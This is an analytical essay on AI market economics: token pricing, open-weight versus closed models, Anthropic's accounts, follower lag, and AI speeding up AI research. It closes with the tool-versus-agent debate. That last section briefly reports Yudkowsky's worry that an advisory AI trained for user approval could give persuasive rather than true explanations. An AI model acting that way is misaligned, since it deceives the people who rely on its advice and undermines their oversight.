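Prices for flagship models are harder to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic both charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for their previous flagships, and both now charge $8 and $40. We would expect close rivals with similar products to match each other's prices, but two companies content to avoid a price war might do the same. To tell which is happening, we would need to know how much each company spends to produce a million tokens, which their price lists don't include,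 and whether customers would leave if one company raised its $8 price to $9.

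## Do buyers treat AI models as interchangeable?

Suppose OpenAI raised the price of its leading model from $8 to $9 per million input tokens while Anthropic kept charging $8. If buyers saw the two models as interchangeable, OpenAI would lose nearly all its customers, just as a wheat farmer would if he charged an eighth more than the farm next door. If most customers stayed, it would be because they preferred something about OpenAI's model or because switching would cost them more than paying the higher price.

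The most detailed evidence on what buyers do comes from a study by Demirer and colleagues. The first version, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper from December 2025, uses data from OpenRouter and from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The new version, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, uses data from OpenRouter alone.

### Whose purchases the data cover

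OpenRouter gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection and one bill, for a fee of about 5 per cent. It publishes the price of each model and the number of tokens that model handles, and the researchers collected these figures daily through 2025. Switching between models is unusually easy there, so we would expect OpenRouter's customers to be more sensitive to price than most buyers. They mainly build apps, often at young companies, and programming accounted for nearly half of recent use.

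The Azure data run from July 2023 to June 2025 and probably include more established companies. They also record what each company used, whereas OpenRouter mostly publishes totals. But Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, and none from Anthropic or Google.

Neither source covers people who use ChatGPT or similar apps, companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, or anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines. Direct sales are much larger than OpenRouter's. In late 2025 OpenRouter handled about 1 trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's service for developers had averaged 8.6 trillion a day in October, according to *State of AI*, a study of OpenRouter by the investment firm a16z.

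### A 90 per cent discount

Demirer and colleagues fitted an equation relating the prices of 152 models to their quality, whether their weights were open, and other features. They measured quality with an index that combines eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They found that an open-weight model cost roughly 87 per cent less than an otherwise similar closed model with the same score. Other versions of the equation gave discounts of 85 to 91 per cent, which the researchers round to 90.

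Closed models handled most of the tokens, though they would have sold almost nothing if buyers had cared only about the score and the price. The paper's introduction puts the open-weight share consistently below 30 per cent, but in the researchers' weekly figures it rose from about 25 per cent in January 2025 to 45 per cent in August. It then fell back to 25 per cent by December as customers took up a cheap closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

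Closed models may be better in ways the tests miss, or buyers may distrust open-weight models because of privacy, weaker customer support or an unfamiliar name. *Tokens Aren't Fungible* stresses trust and brand, noting that test scores alone explain only 10 per cent of the variation in price and that adding the developer's identity to the fuller equation explains another 13 per cent. But this doesn't prove buyers are paying for a name. If one developer's models are more reliable on long jobs, and the eight tests don't measure that, the developer's name will predict a high price even if nobody cares about the brand.

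OpenRouter's customers have since moved heavily towards open-weight models. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, took these figures from the marketplace's charts of paid use:

| | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight share of tokens | 32% | 70% |
| Average price per million tokens, closed | $1.21 | $0.52 |
| Average price per million tokens, open-weight | $0.28 | $0.084 |
| Closed price divided by open-weight price | 4.3 | 6.2 |

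Closed models handled only three in ten tokens in October but received 72 per cent of the spending. Nicolas concludes that buyers don't see open and closed models as interchangeable, and that the premium for closed models is growing. The first conclusion is sound for the marketplace as a whole, because so many customers could have paid a sixth of the price and didn't. The second depends on how we measure the premium. The ratio of the two prices rose, but the difference between them fell from $0.93 to $0.44. Both prices are averages over whatever people bought, so the ratio could have risen because customers kept closed models for their hardest work and moved everything else to the cheapest model they could find.

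Some companies treat closed and open-weight models as substitutes. *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure* quotes Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers. Harvey gave Kimi 2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, extra training and tried it on 100 legal tasks. The model fully passed 15 of them for $84, while Anthropic's Claude Opus passed 14 for $954. A one-task difference is too small to mean much, so the choice for this work depended on price. Another company, Lindy, moved all its traffic from Anthropic to DeepSeek and expected to save millions of dollars.

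Harvey and Lindy build AI products, so they have a large AI bill to cut and the skills to test and adapt a model. Ordinary businesses have been slower to switch. In September, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that only 3.6 per cent of the companies that manage their spending through the American firm Ramp use open-weight or Chinese models.

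### Fast turnover, mostly within one brand

On OpenRouter in 2025, a model typically held first place for only a few months. The ten most popular models in December had about 60 per cent of the market, and none of them had existed in February. Among companies, Anthropic's share peaked at 50 per cent early in the year, and Google then led with just over 40 per cent. In late August, xAI took a large share with its programming model, Grok Code Fast 1.

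Demirer and colleagues examined what happened around individual releases and found that buyers don't simply go wherever the best offer is. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as fast as use of the new model rose, because Anthropic's customers were upgrading. Use of OpenAI's and Google's models hardly changed. Use of Grok Code Fast 1 grew enormously without any visible drop in use of the other leading models, perhaps because xAI offered it free through a popular programming tool and so attracted work that nobody had been paying for.

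The evidence from these releases is limited because the researchers saw only daily totals, not individual customers. If equal numbers of customers had switched from Google to Anthropic and from Anthropic to Google, the totals would look the same as if nobody had switched.

The Azure records follow individual companies. In mid-2023 more than three-quarters of them used a single model in any given month, and by mid-2025 only slightly more than half did. Most of those using several models still put over 90 per cent of their tokens through one, which the researchers take as a sign that companies were trying out the others rather than dividing up their work. Companies could do this without being loyal to a model, just as most households buy electricity from one company at a time even though another company's electricity is no different. A better test is whether a company moves its main work when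 a rival becomes cheaper, but we can't learn much about this from the Azure data because the second model was often another of OpenAI's.

### Buying better models, then cheaper ones

Through most of 2025, buyers used falling prices to get better models. The average price on OpenRouter stayed close to $1 per million input tokens and ranged from about $2 to $4 for output, even though the price of any given level of capability fell sharply. Over the same year, the median model in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on an index where the best model scored just over 0.7.

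People paid for better models only where they expected to benefit. Programmers used models with an average score of 0.51, while people who wanted translations used models that averaged 0.32 and paid $0.17 per million input tokens. Models well below the best available handled nine-tenths of all tokens, so last year's quality was good enough for most of the market's work.

The average price then fell from $0.88 per million tokens at the start of January 2026 to $0.14 at the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on OpenRouter's annual figures. Much of this fall had little to do with competition. Agents send the same instructions and files to a model again at every step of a job, and suppliers charge much less for text they have recently processed. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that by November, accounts that behaved like agents were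 sending 79 per cent of tokens, up from 19 per cent a year earlier. OpenRouter attributes 33 per cent of the fall to this reuse, 28 per cent to customers switching to cheaper open-weight models, and 16 per cent to a growing proportion of input, which is cheaper than output.

The average price American businesses pay has also fallen, from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 by September, according to Ramp's data. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, told Roytburg that developers had been forced to cut prices and that customers were choosing simpler models. Some employers now set a mid-priced model as the default, so staff have to ask for the best one.

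### How easily buyers leave over price

Elasticity measures how sensitive buyers are to price, and it depends on who raises the price. If every petrol station in a country charged 1 per cent more, drivers would buy slightly less petrol, so the elasticity would be low. If only one station did, and drivers saw no difference between it and the one across the road, it could lose most of its customers. Elasticity between sellers of identical goods should therefore be very high, and in Bertrand's model it is infinite.

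Open-weight models make it possible to check this, because many companies host the same file. OpenRouter had listed 27 hosting companies by November 2024 and 90 by December 2025, and fourteen open-weight models had at least ten hosts each. Demirer and colleagues estimated an equation that, slightly simplified, looks like this:

log(tokens) = *β* × log(price) + speed and other features + model-and-date effect + host effect

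The model-and-date effect controls for anything that changes demand for a model across all hosts on a given day, such as a good review. The host effect controls for lasting differences between hosts, such as a better reputation. *β* therefore measures how a host's sales change as its price moves relative to other hosts of the same model. The estimate was −1.11, which means an elasticity of 1.11, with a margin of error from roughly 0.7 to 1.5.

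At an elasticity of 1.11, a host that raised its price by 10 per cent would lose only about 10 per cent of its sales. Its revenue would hardly change, but it would process fewer tokens, so its profit would rise. A seller facing a constant elasticity *E* maximises its profit by charging *E*/(*E* − 1) times its marginal cost, which here is about ten times. It is hard to believe that companies selling the same model as their competitors could charge that much. Weighted by usage, hosts of open-weight models changed their prices in 10.5 per cent of weeks, compared with 0.9 per cent for closed models, and on average their prices fell. Companies that could safely charge ten times their costs would have little reason to change prices so often or to lower them.

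The true elasticity is probably higher than the estimate, at least over longer periods. The researchers warn that they could not fully separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price. If a host wins a large customer, begins to run short of chips and raises its price, its sales and price rise together, so buyers look indifferent to price even if they aren't. The estimate also captures only quick reactions, and a company may need months to notice a cheaper host and check that it's reliable. However, some of the measured sensitivity comes from OpenRouter's software rather than from the people paying, because customers can let it choose a host for them, partly by price.

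But part of the low estimate may be real, because even in hosting, the closest AI comes to a commodity, companies offering the same model differ in ways that matter to buyers. Some hosts are more than five times as fast as the slowest, and faster ones tend to charge more. Hosts can also limit the length of a request or store the weights with less precision, which saves money and can change the answers. They are based in different countries and have different rules about keeping customers' data.

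The study has no comparable estimate for closed models. Nearly all companies licensed to sell a closed model charge the developer's own price, so buyers have no price differences to react to. How many customers OpenAI would lose by charging $9 is therefore still unknown. Ramp's data provide only limited evidence. In September, businesses were paying an average of $0.90 per million tokens for Anthropic's models and $0.48 for OpenAI's, and Anthropic had charged nearly double all year without losing its market. Kharazian thought that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power" but that its advantage was shrinking as OpenAI gained a larger share of tokens.

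An elasticity just above 1 between hosts also implies a lower elasticity for the whole market, since a customer who leaves one host usually goes to another. The researchers therefore doubted that cheaper tokens would quickly raise total spending, the effect suggested by Nadella's comparison with Jevons and coal. They allowed that it could happen over a longer period. In 2026, total spending on OpenRouter did rise, to 8.4 times its January level, as customers bought 52 times as many paid tokens. If the lower price had caused all of that growth, the market's elasticity would be about 2.1. But better models and the spread of agents would have increased sales even at January's prices, so 2.1 is almost certainly too high.

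### What Anthropic earns

Profits are another way to tell whether a product is a commodity. Anthropic made its accounts public in October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file before selling shares to the American public. An amended version in November added the third quarter. The table combines figures from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, with first-quarter figures calculated by subtraction.

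| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the company took in about $0.40 for every dollar it spent on computing in early 2025, and $2.08 by the June quarter of 2026. Its operating profit that quarter was 8 per cent of revenue, after paying to train new models. Some headlines reported a loss of about $80 billion for the half-year, but nearly all of that was an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had raised money with notes that investors could convert into shares, and the notes rose in value as the company did.

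Anthropic blames the third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power, rented at short notice for much more than it pays under its long-term contracts, and on $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, again around 8 per cent of revenue.

A much higher margin, 85 per cent, has also circulated, for example in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. According to Nicolas, this is the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. Those costs were $4.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, against revenue of $33.2 billion. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the June quarter alone, so most of its computing bill must fall outside those direct costs. One analyst got a margin of about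 65 per cent by including in direct costs the fees Anthropic pays to cloud companies and the cost of serving people who use Claude for free.

On these figures, Anthropic's customers pay three to seven times the direct cost of serving them. Direct cost is not quite marginal cost, but this is far more than Bertrand's identical sellers could charge. It fits the earlier example of a company that has to charge $3 for a batch of tokens costing $1 because it must also pay for training. The high price doesn't prove that Anthropic's models are better than everyone else's, because a shortage can raise the price of any commodity far above its cost. Computing power is evidently scarce, since Anthropic paid so much extra to get it quickly.

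OpenAI is harder to judge because it has not published comparable accounts. Its annualised revenue was closer to $50 billion than to the widely reported $70 billion, according to Patience (2026) in *Patience on AI*. Annualised revenue is one month's sales multiplied by twelve, and companies don't all count it the same way. More importantly, it leaves out costs, so it can't show whether OpenAI is making or losing money by selling more at lower prices.

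### Can a developer keep its advantage?

A model loses its value quickly. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released in the six months before September. Even new models face price pressure. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new versions and discounts for large customers reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. In August the company cancelled a planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-priced model, from $2 to $3 per million input tokens, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*.

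A developer can still do well if it keeps releasing better models that people will pay for, even if its old models soon become almost worthless. Nicolas argues that the leading AI companies are in this position. Open-weight models catch up with a given closed model in three or four months, but OpenAI and Anthropic typically release a new one every eight weeks, so they always have a model they can charge extra for. The two companies took 86 per cent of corporate spending on AI in late 2026, up from 67 per cent a year earlier. We would expect that share to fall if corporate buyers were coming to see their models as a commodity.

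The comparison with newspapers leaves out how expensive it is to stay ahead in AI. A good edition of a newspaper doesn't make later ones more expensive to produce. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and much of the earlier portion was in contracts that it can't cancel even if customers stop wanting its models. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company expects to lose to its rivals unless AI takes over much of its research.

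Customers can also leave fairly easily. Lorica notes that many large ones can cut their spending before their contracts end. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell rival models. Google has launched an agent that chooses between its own Gemini and Anthropic's Claude for each job based on quality and cost. If many companies let software like this choose, price differences that a busy manager would ignore could shift a lot of spending from one model to another.

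Developers would prefer to sell something harder to compare. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told investors in September that she would like large customers to pay for completed work instead of tokens. A buyer can compare two token prices in seconds, but comparing two offers to handle a company's insurance claims means checking how well each system does the job.

Open-weight models may hold down what developers can charge even where few people use them. Suppose a company values a contract review by an open-weight model at $10 and can get one for $1, which leaves it $9 better off. A closed model's review is worth $12 to the company, so its developer can charge up to $3 before the open-weight model becomes the better deal. Then someone releases an improved open-weight model whose reviews are worth $11.50, still for $1. The closed model's developer must now halve its price to $1.50 to keep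 the customer, even though the customer hasn't bought any reviews from the open-weight model.

Patience argues that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". This fits Ramp's customers well, since few of them use such models but the prices they pay have dropped sharply. Friar said that OpenAI had cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 per cent since its launch, making it cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models. However, competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could have produced the same cuts, and nobody has measured how much of the drop came from that and how much from open-weight models. On OpenRouter, open-weight models have also won market share and now handle most of the tokens.

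The limit also applies only if the open-weight model can do the job. If its contract reviews miss the clause that matters, they may be worth nothing to the company. The price of a closed model that finds the clause is then limited by competition from its nearest closed rival or by the cost of a lawyer's time.

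## Will followers keep catching up with the leading developers?

A developer can charge extra for its best model until rivals match it. At the end of 2026, that took them a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the closed models on sale, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In an analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October.

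### Why the estimates differ

Raschka took each open-weight model's score on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis and found the day when a publicly available closed model first scored as high. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

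Followers have stayed within a few months of the leading developers since 2024, but the lag isn't clearly shrinking. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Dborin measured the lag in much the same way in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* and expected it to be gone by that date. Raschka estimated the lag at three months.

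The measured lag can be very different on another set of tests. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, so a lag of 71 days means it matched a model from that May, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o. But SemiAnalysis compared the models on four other tests and found that no open-weight model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December, a lag of about seven months.

The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* uses about 110 results from 17 benchmarks to estimate that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, and followers may do this more than leaders. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results are similarly uneven. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 at launch on a different index from Artificial Analysis, ahead of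 Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. But it came thirteenth in Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they do in real users' sessions, according to the Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026).

Followers may also be further behind at some skills than at others. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a cybersecurity lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. After Barry's analysis, AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro and found that it attacked three simulated networks about as well as a closed model from June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held. The cybersecurity lag may be partly deliberate, because Moonshot reduced the model's ability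 to write working attacks before releasing it, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure. But when the American and British institutes tested its hacking skills in July, it scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

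All these comparisons leave out the models that developers keep private. Suppose a company finishes a model in June, uses it privately until September and then puts it on sale, and a follower matches it in December. The public lag is three months, but the true lag is six. Raschka warns that developers may have reached the scores in the comparison earlier with private models. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026), for example, reports that an internal OpenAI model solved an 80-year-old mathematical problem in May 2026. Followers have private models too, so the true lag could be shorter than the public one, but it is probably longer because the leaders have more reason to hold a model back while they test it or use it in their own research.

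### What helps followers catch up

Followers have an easier job than leaders because they already know what can be done, and often roughly how. Nearly all language models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and DeepSeek published the training method behind R1. Researchers who change jobs also bring unpublished knowledge, such as which promising ideas failed. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. Both companies are based in California, which doesn't enforce most contracts that forbid people to join a competitor.

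Cheaper computing also helps followers catch up. The performance per dollar of AI chips has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate, a training run that cost $1 billion last year would cost about $670 million now, even if training methods had not improved.

A follower can also learn from the leader's model through distillation. It sends that model a huge number of requests, keeps the good replies and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This takes much less computation than reinforcement learning from scratch, in which a model may try a hard problem hundreds of times before it finds a solution to reward. DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model in January 2025 by training six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1.

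Distillation doesn't require the stronger model's weights, because any paying customer can collect the model's replies. But the leading developers' terms forbid customers to train competing models on those replies, and some developers hide their models' intermediate reasoning, which is the most useful part to copy. Distillation also transfers only what appears in the replies, and the brittleness of distilled models could be one reason open-weight models do better on public benchmarks than on private ones. A follower also can't distil a model that its owner hasn't released.

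### What keeps leaders ahead

The cost of training a frontier model rises about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a company that spends $1 billion on a training run this year will need $3.5 billion next year and about $12 billion the year after. A follower that repeats each run a year later, on cheaper chips, would pay about $0.7 billion, then $2.3 billion, then $8.2 billion. Better training methods would lower those costs, but they would still grow as fast as the leader's, so the savings would not make it any easier to stay only a year behind.

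Few companies can raise that much. Anthropic took in $107 billion from its stock market debut and a private share sale, and Pejic argues in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (2026) that access to capital has become a major advantage in itself. Chinese developers, who make most of the best open-weight models, also have far fewer chips than American developers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

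The AI researcher Nathan Lambert found it surprising that followers hadn't fallen behind the leading developers, who have had more money and chips for years (*My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Interconnects, 2026). He expects private data to matter more in future. When people use a company's coding agent, they accept some of its changes, reject others and explain what went wrong, and the company can train its next model on that feedback. Lambert sees this as the first technical area where closed developers could clearly dominate. Developers of open-weight models learn much less from their users, because many users run the models on their own machines or through another company.

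Leading developers can also sell their strongest models only to approved customers, or not sell them at all. They lose sales by doing so, so it makes most sense when a developer gains more from using a model for research than from selling it.

### When AI does its owner's research

Unlike an electricity company, an AI company can use what it sells to develop a better version. If its best model speeds up work on the next one, a small lead could grow.

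Anthropic already uses Claude this way. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code in September, and each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to a company filing cited in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026). Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and producing more code doesn't necessarily mean making more progress.

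Mowshowitz describes the core plan in Anthropic's filing as "closing the loop", which means having AI improve AI with less and less human help. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic also told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest rate the field sustained before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as the plausible cause.

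Writing code is only part of research. Researchers also have to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can do this on eight research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist harmful requests. The model under test proposed an experiment in words, a separate coding agent carried it out, and the model read the results and proposed the next one. The model under test had 40 hours on one powerful chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a task, and *TasteVal* compared each model with the best human attempt.

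Models were scored on how much chip time they needed to match the human expert's result. A model that took 20 hours when the expert took 40 would score 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates the effect on actual progress. Staff from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks working inside Anthropic, interviewing researchers and studying internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't have been surprised by any figure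 from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before depends heavily on which developers' models are included. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but adding other developers' models reduced this to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Outsiders can't check much of the evidence because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. If that's true, followers will have to rediscover the methods, hire people who know them or steal them.

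### Experiments, chips and people

The usual reply is that the steps AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster research can go. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with four for writing code, four for running experiments and two for people to discuss the results and agree on what to do next. If AI makes the coding 45 times faster, the experiments still need as much chip time and the meetings still take as long, so the project takes about six weeks, which is only about 1.6 times as fast.

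Jaffe and Sherburn's result weakens this reply, because a model that chooses better experiments needs fewer of them. If the experiments in the example also go 2.3 times as fast, the whole project takes 3.8 weeks, which is 2.6 times as fast as before. People spend two of those weeks deciding, which is more than half of the total.

But the tasks were deliberately easy to check and gave quick feedback, unlike an experiment that ties up thousands of chips for a month. The models' final results, ignoring how soon they reached them, also showed no acceleration from their trend since 2023 of doubling relative to the experts' about every 15 months. The newest models reach a good answer much sooner, but their final results haven't improved to match.

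Models seem weaker at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked them to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for other human researchers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write research proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what scientists published in 2026. The models picked similar broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. Both studies treat human choices as the right answer, so a model with better ideas than its judges would score lower for them. Epoch AI also gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own staff's work and concluded that they could "not yet" take over that work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch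 Brief*).

These limits make it unlikely that research at Anthropic is anywhere near 45 times as fast, but they are compatible with METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up. They also don't show that the speed-up will stop at that level. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

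### What a three-month lag is worth

If AI progress sped up, a follower that stayed the same number of months behind would have a larger gap in capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, and the best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a follower three months behind is about 3.5 points behind. If progress were four times as fast, the best score would rise by about 56 points a year, and the same three-month lag would be a gap of about 14 points, equal to a year of progress at the current rate.

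| Pace of progress | Points gained per year | Size of a three-month lag | Lag that would keep the gap at 3.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend since September 2024 | 14 | 3.5 points | 3 months |
| Twice as fast | 28 | 7 points | about 6 weeks |
| Four times as fast | 56 | 14 points | about 3 weeks |

The actual gap is already wider than the first row suggests. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed models during 2026, which it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, a four-month lag would be less than 5 points. One explanation is that the best closed models have recently improved faster than the trend. They also improve in jumps, so a big release can immediately widen the gap in points while barely changing the lag in months.

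If a follower had the same chips and methods as the leader, but three months later, its AI would speed up its research just as the leader's had. It would pass through the same stages at the same speed, so the lag would stay at three months while the gap in capability grew. The lag would lengthen only if the follower took longer over each stage than the leader did, perhaps because it had fewer chips or couldn't find out how the leader had done it.

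Followers can also use the leader's AI for their own research, as long as the leader sells access to it. To keep the full benefit for itself, the leader would have to hold back its best model and give up the revenue from selling it. This becomes more tempting as AI contributes more to research, and it would make the models on the market a poorer guide to how capable the best AI is.

This could matter soon if a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI may develop, is right. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Before this update, even the forecaster among them who expected the fastest progress gave this only an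 even chance of happening before 2029.

METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of this below 4 per cent even in their most aggressive model. Most of their simpler methods also point to 2027, although one that extrapolates workers' own estimates of their productivity gives mid-2028. Several of the methods extend trends that are only months old, and the group published quickly, warning that the modelling might contain errors. The forecast is better evidence that a large acceleration could come soon than that it will come in a particular year.

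Even a large lead might not last. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains such a system soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. Stolen weights would let a follower skip the training run, but it would still need enough chips to run the model at the leader's scale.

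## Why might AI remain a tool, and does the argument hold?

AI suppliers could sell tools or agents, whether the market has many suppliers or only a few. The argument that commodity AI would be safe depends on them selling tools. They might do so because models can't do anything more, because buyers prefer tools, or because developers decide to build nothing else. A technical limit would hold however much people wanted agents, but buyers' preferences and developers' decisions can change.

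It also matters whether the claim is that people *can* keep AI as a tool or that it *will* remain one by default. Any car can be driven at 30 miles an hour, but we can't infer from that how fast people will drive on an empty motorway.

### Common knowledge and independent action

Rao comes closest to identifying a technical limit, arguing that language models mostly learn widely shared knowledge. In Rao's account, a new idea first unsettles the few people who encounter it, then a larger group explores it, and eventually it becomes so familiar that it is banal. Models trained on banal knowledge are robust and reliable, while models trained on ideas still at the unsettling stage would be fragile. Rao allows that models can achieve more than their familiar training data would seem to permit in fields with enough regular patterns, such as programming and protein folding.

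If Rao is right that models have commodity knowledge, we should expect less originality from AI, but that doesn't give us a reason to expect it to remain a tool. Commodity knowledge doesn't limit what models can do unsupervised, since an agent that moves money or breaks into a network may need only techniques that thousands of people already use. Rao doesn't claim otherwise, and praises agents for tidying up messy situations, such as decades of downloaded files, better than people normally can.

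### An AI that only makes suggestions

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the classic case for tool AI in 2012. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group that wanted to work out how to build advanced AI agents with safe goals. His argument, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, starts from Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can follow or ignore, and it has no reason to trick anybody.

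According to Karnofsky, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would score best on some measure, given the data they have. A tool then explains that action and its likely effects to the user, while an agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the code that acts. Karnofsky believed this separation was possible with nearly all existing software, and concluded that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle almost any intellectual task.

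The claim that people can build AI this way has held up well. A language model only produces text, and nothing happens in the world until a person or another program acts on it. But this also makes it easy to turn the tool into an agent, because the program that acts on the text can be a short loop. Commenters on Karnofsky's argument anticipated this. One pointed out that anyone with the technology for a general tool would also have it for a general agent, and that people already wanted agents. Another imagined a program that works out how to achieve peace on earth and then prompts the user to press Enter, which is formally a tool even though the user contributes almost nothing.

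Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, also doubted that a person's approval would make a plan safe. When a chess program recommends a move, the full justification is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an advanced tool recommended a DNA sequence that would supposedly produce a cure for cancer, biologists might be unable to confirm it. If developers trained the tool to give explanations that users accept, they might get persuasive explanations rather than true ones.

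Yudkowsky also disputed the claim about defaults. People notice software that makes suggestions because it appears on their screens, but most software acts without human approval. A computer reallocates its memory, a car's stability control applies the brakes, and a trading program buys shares within microseconds.

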